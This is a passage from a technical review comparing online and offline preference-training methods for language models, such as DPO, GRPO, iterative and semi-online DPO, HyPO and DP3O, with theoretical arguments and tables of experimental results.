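For larger models, the best evidence comes from a different task. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to read two to five programs and pick the one that works, using the same number of updates for DPO and GRPO. GRPO's average accuracy was 23.3 points higher than DPO's at 1.5 billion parameters, but only 6.7 points higher at 14 billion. Much of the gap at the smaller size arose because the DPO model gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time.

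At 14 billion parameters, DPO cost about a fifth as much per step as GRPO, even including the cost of creating its dataset. It also caught up with GRPO on the hardest test, where every wrong program passed at least 70% of the checks. DPO scored 67.6% and GRPO 66.8%, a difference within the margin of error. A developer on a limited budget could reasonably choose DPO for this job. However, these models judge code, and the trend may not carry over to models that write it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PPO's advantage over iterative DPO on APPS was largest for the 34-billion-parameter model.

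The pattern also appears outside text. *Align2Speak* (2025) compares DPO and GRPO on a 380-million-parameter speech model with the same prompts. GRPO reproduced the speaker's voice more closely (a similarity score of 0.759 against 0.667) and made fewer pronunciation errors. The difference in errors almost disappeared with a sampling technique that keeps the output closer to the prompt.

Offline data has sometimes given better results than online data. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), two of the three models did better after a first round on stored pairs than after a first round on their own responses. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports another case, in which a small model labelled the pairs for a 3-billion-parameter policy. Offline training did consistently better because the stored responses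 resembled those the small model had been trained to label. During online training, the policy's responses moved further and further from the small model's training data, and the small model's labels became less reliable.

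## Competing explanations for the gap

The online advantage that Tang and colleagues measured is puzzling because online training used no new human judgements. Processing a dataset can't add information about its source, a result known as the data-processing inequality. At best, the preference model keeps all the information in the human comparisons, and in practice it loses some.

### An equivalence theorem

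Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward model makes no difference at all. Suppose the reward model can express exactly the rewards that DPO can express, which are those of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. Fitting it to the preference pairs is then the same problem as minimising the DPO loss, so the result is the implicit reward of the DPO policy:

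$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Reinforcement learning now looks for the policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty. The exact solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, which gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x)$$

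The expensive second stage returns the policy that DPO would have found directly. This holds for any number of comparisons, whatever responses they contain.

The theorem assumes that both stages reach the exact optimum, that the network can represent the best policy, and that the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. Ordinary reward models come close to meeting the third assumption, since they are copies of the language model with a new output layer. But they score the finished response as a whole, while a policy's implicit reward is a sum over the log-probabilities of every token. Since online training does better in practice, at least one assumption must fail, and the competing explanations differ mainly over which one.

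### Responses that the dataset does not cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, look for the cause in the responses that are missing from the dataset. Coverage is a measure of how well the training responses represent the ones that a trained policy might give. Song and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the dataset's responses. Global coverage then requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that

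$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

for every prompt, every response and every policy $\pi$ that training could produce. Partial coverage requires such a limit, $C_d$, only for policies within a KL divergence of $d$ from the reference model.

Global coverage is hard for a language model to satisfy. If training could produce a policy that always gives one particular response, and the reference model assigns that response a log-probability of −40, then $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

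The two conditions lead to two bounds on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. Let $J$ be the true expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Leaving out constants,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \lesssim C_{\mathrm{glo}}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \lesssim C_{2B/\beta}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$ are the root-mean-square errors of the implicit reward and of the reward model on the reference model's responses. The online bound also assumes that the reward model's scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. The exact solution then can't make any response more than $\exp(2B/\beta)$ times as likely as it is under the reference model, which keeps its divergence from that model below $2B/\beta$. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is 20 nats. Policies further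 away don't need to be covered, because online training would never produce them.

DPO has no such protection. Suppose there are three possible responses. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. People prefer the first to the second 60% of the time, and $\beta = 1$.

| | First | Second | Third | Average DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
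| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.02 |
| Policy B | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.673 | infinite |

Both trained policies make the first response 1.5 times as likely as the second. The loss depends only on this ratio, so it is the same for both, even though Policy A is the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective and Policy B assigns 10% of its probability to output that was never compared with any other.

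Xu and colleagues gave a similar example, but it assumed that people always prefer the same response. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even when preferences are uncertain and the implicit reward is nearly right. Policy B's implicit rewards for the first two responses are each too low by only 0.105, but its divergence is infinite, so $J$ is minus infinity.

A reward model would lead to policy B only if it gave the third response an infinite score. The coverage result is compatible with the equivalence theorem because the theorem requires both methods to express the same set of rewards, and a bounded reward model can't express the infinite values that DPO's implicit reward can take. Song and colleagues acknowledge that online training would fail on the same example if scores had no limit. They defend assuming a limit by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during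 training, whereas nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward.

If the reference model gave the third response one time in a million instead of never, as a real language model might, policy B's divergence would be about 1.07 nats. The problem for DPO would remain, because the response would almost never appear in a dataset. But the online guarantee looks weaker too, because a policy about one nat from the reference model can give some response 100,000 times as often as the reference model does, which makes $C_d$ at least 100,000 at that distance. The bounds are good evidence about which method is safer, but not about how large the gap should be.

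The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) recommends against DPO when the preference data covers the possible answers poorly.

Coverage can also improve during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse DPO in rounds, with new pairs from the latest policy each time. Each round moves the policy closer to the target, so the next round's responses tell the learner more about it. To get within a distance $\delta$ of the target, offline training needs at least about $C/\delta^2$ comparisons in the worst case. Training in rounds needs about

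$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\delta^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\delta}\right)$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target and $R$ limits how far away the target can be. If $C$ is 10,000, $R$ is 5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, these come to a million comparisons and about 40,000, leaving out constants.

This is a large saving, but Kim and colleagues assume that a perfect source of human preferences labels every new pair. Their theory explains why fresh judgements are so useful, but not why fresh responses help when a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels them.

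### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, which they illustrate with a maze. Checking a finished route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but walking the maze requires knowing the right turn at every junction. A policy trained directly on comparisons between routes has to learn all the turns from those comparisons. If a reward model is trained on them instead, it only has to learn the check, and reinforcement learning can then find the turns.

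Many problems in computer science seem to have this generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If preference problems have it too, learning a simple reward model will take far fewer comparisons than learning a complicated policy. Reinforcement learning then returns only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all the policies DPO has to choose from. Swamy and colleagues say in the version published in 2026 that two-stage training therefore requires less data.

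The equivalence theorem seems to rule this out, because it matches every reward to a policy. Swamy and colleagues reply that the match is much easier to compute in one direction. Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only logarithms, but computing a policy from a reward for finished responses means working out, after every token, how good the possible endings are, which is the whole reinforcement learning problem. They also have to assume that a large network needs fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one. This is often true of neural networks, but researchers don't agree on why.

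### Testing six hypotheses

Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation against five others by training Pythia, a series of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO in both arms to rule out differences between algorithms. The offline arm trained on the human comparisons. For the other arm, they started from the same checkpoint and trained a reward model on the same comparisons, then sampled 25 summaries per prompt and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They call this online training, but it is one round of iterative DPO because all the sampling comes before the updates.

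With the same settings and number of training steps, training on the fresh summaries gave a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, as judged by GPT-4o. The lead stayed about the same when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data. After offline DPO, a round of training on fresh samples also improved the policy more than a second pass over the human comparisons did. The comparisons evidently still contained information that DPO had not extracted.

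Tang and colleagues concluded that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has explained why they would be valuable when the labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. With that reward model and unlimited computation, one could find the best policy without sampling. The objection is sound in principle, but no practical algorithm can consider every possible response, and sampling may be a good way to choose which ones to consider.

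One version of that idea is that redundant samples make the search easier, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original clues determine the answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the number of fresh pairs but barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against a benefit that keeps growing with the number of samples, though the first batch may already have provided most of the possible gain.

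They have four objections to coverage as the full explanation:

- Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, as Song and colleagues do in a method called HyPO, does not bring it up to the level of PPO.
- SimPO does well on several benchmarks without any reference model to stay close to.
- Online training also wins on some tasks where staying close to the reference model has little value.
- Their own two arms used the same regularisation, and the gap was still there.

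The first explanation is the most convincing. The last is weaker than it looks because Nguyen and colleagues found that the same DPO loss restrains the policy more reliably when the preference pairs are fresh.

Another possibility is that reward models can make better use of varied data. The human comparisons in the summary dataset cover responses from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the starting model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. Fresh samples still improved the policy already trained with offline DPO. But when offline and online training both began from the starting model, they now did about equally well. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since online training only relabels the same kind of summaries with a less reliable judge. The result also suggests that part of the original gap was due to the source of the stored responses, which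 is hard to explain by the difficulty of the task alone.

The remaining hypothesis is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues confirmed that they do. A separate reward model picked better summaries in best-of-$n$ than an implicit reward, and the advantage grew with $n$. But it was also more accurate on held-out human comparisons, where the responses are familiar, so better generalisation to unfamiliar responses can't be the original cause of the difference.

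They argue that their own hypothesis predicts all of these results, and they ran further tests that could have counted against it. If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. As this predicts, reward models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well in best-of-$n$ as models of the same size, and larger ones did no better. However, Gao and colleagues optimised hard against their reward models and found that larger ones allowed higher peaks in quality, so the result may depend on the amount of optimisation against the reward model.

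Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the generation-verification gap. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. The round of fresh samples improved the offline policy by at most about 1 point. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. Applying this metric requires the human summary, and anyone who has that summary can copy it, so judging is as hard as writing. Fresh samples gave no improvement in this test, while a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

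These two results are the best evidence for the hypothesis, but both have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model isn't given the human summary for a new prompt, so it was probably inaccurate. Training against an inaccurate reward model shouldn't help, whichever explanation is right.

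The experiment on dataset size doesn't decide between the explanations either. The hypothesis predicts that the gap disappears with enough data, because the comparisons would eventually teach the policy everything it needs to learn. Swamy and colleagues saw no narrowing, and take this to mean that the dataset is far too small. The coverage explanation would predict the same result, since more comparisons from the same source contain few new kinds of response.

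### The separate preference model

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue that much of the advantage of online methods comes from the separate preference model. If they are right, a developer should be able to get some of that advantage without generating new responses.

The controlled experiment used single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A 7-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the pairs and later judged the results. The policies had 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters, and a separate preference model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same data. Three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes. The separate model also estimated the gold model's preference probabilities more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit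 reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses.

A better judge need not produce a better writer. Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two among their offline policies. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the link more directly with a method called DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation). It keeps the stored responses and changes only the labels:

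1. Train a separate preference model on the stored pairs.
2. Use it to estimate, for each pair, the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response really is the better one.
3. Train the policy on the same pairs, with these probabilities as soft labels.

The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}} = -t \log p_\theta - (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta), \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the chosen response winning, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, which pushes $p_\theta$ towards 1 for every pair. If $\hat p$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.85, and the loss starts pulling $p_\theta$ back once it goes higher. Unlike IPO's fixed target, this one is lower for close calls than for clear wins.

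The table gives results for the larger policy. The win rate is an average over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO and about 68% more than plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of iterative DPO, which is generous, because it closed half the gap between plain and iterative DPO. Still, it did so without any new responses, using labels that contain no human information beyond the original comparisons.

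Softer labels alone don't explain the improvement. Two methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than plain DPO, and DP3O did worse when the soft labels came from an implicit reward instead of a separate model. The gains were smaller on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.1% with DPO to 17.6% with DP3O for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

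Experiments with wrong labels show that the value of fresh responses depends on how well they are labelled. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the preferences, win rates were 59.6% for DP3O, 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for DPO. With 45% flipped, they were 39.9%, 11.3% and 37.6%. Each round of sampling gives a bad preference model more chances to do damage.

### Why an implicit reward judges worse

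Zhang et al. and Swamy et al. both suggest that the implicit reward is harder to learn because it must also serve as a policy. In a test by Zhang et al., a policy could memorise randomly flipped preferences through its implicit reward, while a separate model with the same underlying network stayed at chance. This suggests that the implicit reward can fit many more patterns, including meaningless ones, and so needs more data to find the right one.

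*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that a policy has to learn to write good answers before its implicit reward can recognise them. The implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed. A correct answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to three in a billion can therefore get a clearly higher reward than a wrong answer whose probability stays the same, even though the policy would almost never produce the correct answer.

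One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training, a 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% for a separate reward model. However, the 1-billion-parameter model wrote no valid routes itself.

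Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. Updating a separate reward model on one response changes the rewards of other responses according to how similar their internal representations are, which mostly reflects meaning. With an implicit reward, the effect also depends on which tokens the responses share, so an update can lower the reward of a paraphrase. In one experiment, they trained both kinds of reward model on statements of agreement and disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The separate model remained 100% accurate, while the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2%, meaning it ranked almost all the paraphrases in the wrong order. Likelihood displacement, where training against "Never" also lowered the probability of "No", looks like a related problem.

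The table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback.

| Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row is a reason not to treat separate reward models as better in general. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may contribute to online policies writing better, as Swamy and colleagues argue. But they reject the gap as an explanation for why implicit rewards are less accurate than separate reward models, which removes one of the results that Swamy and colleagues count as evidence for their account.

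### How far each explanation goes

Explanations that leave out timing have trouble accounting for Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled data. The data contained all the responses from an online run, with labels from a separate preference model, yet it helped little. Neither better labels nor a wider range of stored responses can therefore fully explain the gap. The results fit better with the idea that a policy needs correction on the responses it is currently likely to give, which a static measure of coverage does not capture.

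These explanations conflict less than they seem to. In Song and colleagues' online bound, the shortfall depends on the product of coverage and the reward model's error. Sampling helps with coverage because training can then penalise responses missing from the dataset, and a separate reward model often has a smaller error. HyPO changes only the restraint on the policy and DP3O changes only the labels, and each recovers part of the online advantage. A generation-verification gap may be one reason the error is smaller, but it is the least directly tested of the proposed causes so far, because no one has measured the complexity of a reward model or a policy.

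All of this evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks and models. Swamy and colleagues studied only summarisation, with small models. Song and colleagues used summarisation policies with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and in their chat experiment trained only the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiment used fewer than 5,000 training prompts. Most of the judges were language models.

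In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL Is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) found that methods with a verifier beat methods without one on mathematics at 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They expect the difference to widen as models write longer answers. This advantage is much less puzzling than the gap in preference training, because checking the final answer adds information that a set of worked solutions may lack. Swamy and colleagues make a similar prediction for preference training. If they are right, the gap between online and offline methods should be larger for long conversations and for agents that plan over many steps, where a good outcome is easy to recognise but hard to bring about.

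## Refreshing the data at intervals

Online training can beat offline training even if the model that generates the responses isn't refreshed at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues place offline and online training on a scale set by $s$, the number of policy updates between refreshes of that model. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and offline at $s = \infty$.

### Iterative and semi-online DPO

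Iterative DPO refreshes the data once per pass through the prompts. One round goes like this:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the latest checkpoint.
2. Score them, and keep a better and a worse one as a preference pair.
3. Run DPO on all the pairs.
4. Use the trained policy as the checkpoint for the next round.

The developer also has to choose a reference model, which can be the original model throughout or the checkpoint that starts each round. Suppose the reward stays fixed and every round reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Each round with a new reference model then multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, so after $k$ rounds

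$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, $k$ rounds with $\beta$ would give the same policy as a single round with $\beta/k$. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$, the probability of the better response is 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. If every round used the original reference model, it would stay at 73%. Updating the reference model therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point with each round.

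Semi-online DPO uses the same procedure with shorter rounds. With batches of 64 prompts and $s = 100$, the same version of the model answers 6,400 prompts before the next refresh. Many machines can generate these answers in parallel, without waiting for the trainer after every batch.

### How often the data needs refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. For mathematics, they used problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. They removed proofs, which are hard to check, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right without useful reasoning. A program checked each final answer, and each DPO pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. The table gives accuracy on three test sets, averaged over 50 attempts per problem.

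| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Refreshing the generating model every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it at every update. The differences between the last four rows are mostly within the margin of error. The gap to offline DPO is larger, but it may not come entirely from the difference in responses, because the semi-online and online DPO runs, unlike the offline run, also updated the reference model.

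The chat experiment is cleaner in this respect because every run kept the original reference model. Its 1,000 prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and its reward model was Athene, which has 8 billion parameters. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on ArenaHard, two chat benchmarks judged by a language model.

| Training | AlpacaEval (GPT-4 judge) | ArenaHard (GPT-4 judge) | ArenaHard (GPT-4o judge) |
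|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6% | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7% | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh responses clearly help here too, but how often to refresh them depends on the judge. When GPT-4 judges ArenaHard, training with $s = 10$ gives over 90% of online DPO's improvement over offline DPO. When GPT-4o judges, it gives only about 40%, and GRPO becomes the highest-scoring method. The evidence that semi-online training matches online training is therefore stronger for mathematics than for chat.

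The responses in the offline runs came from the starting model rather than another model, so the pairs were on-policy at first and became outdated only because the policy changed.

Semi-online training is already in commercial use. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites users' queries for a video search service and receives tens of thousands of training updates a week. Its developers build a new set of preference pairs for each phase of training, because copying parameters to the generating machines after every update would take too long overall. They report results consistent with those of Lanchantin and colleagues.

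### Unstable runs and changes in length

DPO runs often diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the problem by increasing a small constant in Adam, the optimiser that determines the size of each update. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size plus this constant. If the constant is tiny, even gradients close to zero lead to full-sized updates, which are mostly noise. Increasing it made training slower but more stable.

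In chat training, $s = 100$ was too unstable to use. With 1,000 prompts and batches of 32, a full pass took about 32 updates, so the policy would have trained on the same responses about three times before each refresh.

As training went on, responses grew longer on the chat task and shorter on the other. The chat responses grew because Athene tends to give longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted the reward for length only when selecting the final checkpoint, which limits the damage but leaves the incentive for longer responses in place during training.

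In mathematics, responses sometimes collapsed to a few words. The starting model's shorter answers were more often correct, and an unstable run could turn this pattern into a preference for extremely short answers. The collapse was more likely when the reference model stayed fixed, so a stronger tie to the original model did not make training more stable here.

The policy's entropy also fell sharply in the semi-online and online mathematics runs, whether they used DPO or GRPO. An entropy bonus did not reliably prevent this. The offline run showed no fall, but its entropy measurements used the stored responses, so they could have missed one.

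### Training on both kinds of reward

Lanchantin and colleagues then combined the two tasks, using the checker for mathematics and the reward model for chat. All these runs used online DPO.

| Training | Math500 | ArenaHard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 61.2 |
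| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 57.1 |

Training only on chat lowered the model's mathematics score by 12.4 points. Starting from the mathematics checkpoint did not help, because chat training then lowered the score by more than the model had gained. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts in each batch kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics.

The mixed run also beat the chat-only run at chat, but it had 50,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000. The run that did chat first is better evidence that mathematics training helps with chat, because its second stage added no chat prompts and still raised the ArenaHard score by 12 points. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the score rose because the chat benchmarks include mathematics and coding questions. If so, the gain may not extend to requests such as writing a poem or a letter.

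### Models that learn more from stored pairs

All of these runs began from one capable model. Sun and colleagues found that weaker models can respond quite differently. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using either stored UltraFeedback pairs or pairs sampled from the current policy in each round. Both used the same prompts, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. Each round took about 480 updates. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

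| Data in each round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.45 points from fresh data and 3.14 from stored data. Zephyr, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, gained 5.58 points from fresh data and 12.65 from stored data. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, lost 1.60 points on fresh data and gained 0.16 from stored data, although changes this small could easily be noise. Zephyr reached 33.3% after a stored round followed by a fresh one, compared with 19.2% after two fresh rounds.

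Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model is weak and rarely writes a good response. Comparing two of its own responses therefore teaches it little about what people prefer, and it needs varied pairs from elsewhere. Once it can write reasonably good responses, it enters the second stage, "preference fine-tuning", where the quality of the responses matters more than their variety.

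To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were better than the stored ones, but the two in each pair were more alike, as measured by the gap between their log-probabilities. A first round of training on the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, less than half the gain from a first round on stored pairs. After a first round on stored pairs, a second round on the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on stored pairs and 12.5 for one on Zephyr's own responses.

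The Llama-3 responses were off-policy for Zephyr in both rounds, so freshness can't explain why they became more useful than the stored pairs. But Zephyr's own responses still worked best in the second round, so quality and variety don't fully explain the results.

Sun and colleagues also propose a test of which stage a model is in:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the current policy and two from the stored dataset.
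2. Have the preference model compare each of the policy's responses with each stored one, which makes four comparisons.
3. If the stored responses win more often overall, train on them. Otherwise, train on fresh samples.

On 2,000 prompts, this takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training. At the start, Llama-3 won 62% of its comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. These win rates correctly predicted which data would be better for each model. After a round of training on stored pairs, Zephyr won 66%, which correctly predicted that it should switch.

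The test failed for Zephyr after a fresh round. The model won 58% of comparisons, which favoured fresh data, but it then gained 8.5 points from stored data and 5.5 from fresh data. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the fresh responses, which won only 46% of comparisons with stored ones under a stronger judge. PairRM had preferred the fresh responses, so the choice of judge is critical. The test also failed badly with SLiC-HF, an older preference loss. After a stored round, the test favoured fresh data for Llama-3, but the model's win rate then dropped from 28.9% to 12.7%.

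These results limit what developers can conclude from the Llama-3.1 experiments. A model that has already had extensive preference training will probably benefit from fresh responses immediately, while one that has just finished supervised fine-tuning may do better with a round of good stored pairs first.

### Fresh samples without labels

Labelling fresh responses requires a reward model or judge, and HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation) avoids this cost. At each step, Song and colleagues apply the DPO loss to stored pairs and sample new responses from the policy only to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. The method minimises

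$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each new response, the program compares its log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, and pushes it down in proportion to any increase. Take the earlier case of a response missing from the dataset, which the policy gives 10% of the time and the reference model once in a million. It will appear in about one sample in ten, with a log-ratio of 11.5, so the KL term will push it down hard.

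Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset), with three runs per method. GPT-4 judged the win rates.

| Policy size | Method | Win rate | Reward model score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

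HyPO reduced the divergence by 40% for the smaller policy and 29% for the larger one. Win rates rose by 4 to 6 points but stayed below PPO's. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the model's average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

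Song and colleagues say that HyPO preserves DPO's efficiency. This is fair for memory, because HyPO needs no reward model or value model, but it still has to generate text throughout training. Their summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so generating them took little compute, but long responses would take much more.

### Reweighting old responses

Importance weighting tries to get some of the benefit of fresh samples without generating any. An average over the current policy's responses equals an average over the reference model's responses, provided that each response counts in proportion to how much more likely the policy has made it. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to DPO by multiplying each pair's loss by

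$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)},\; \epsilon\right)$$

The cap $\epsilon$ stops a few pairs with huge weights from dominating training. DPO already computes all four probabilities, so the weights require almost no extra computation.

In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, training lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and that of the rejected one by 13. The pair's weight is then $e^{-16}$, or about one in nine million. The policy has almost stopped giving either response, so the pair no longer affects training. As this happens to more pairs, training slows and eventually stops by itself.

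Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write summaries and used a gold reward model as the judge. At a low KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version did not. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones in 74.0% of comparisons, against 71.1% for plain DPO. The gains on general chat were small, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 6.3% compared with 5.8%.

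Weighting can stop the policy from learning from irrelevant pairs, but it can't add responses that the dataset lacks or show whether the policy's new responses are any good. The weights also give the right average only if the reference model wrote the stored responses. Other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, for example, so the weights don't give the right average there.

### How old a sample can be

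Asynchronous training raises the same problem on a much shorter timescale, because its responses are often a few updates out of date. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes policy lag, which is how many updates old the generating model is, from policy drift, which is how much the model's token probabilities have changed. Drift makes the data misleading, although lag is easy to count.

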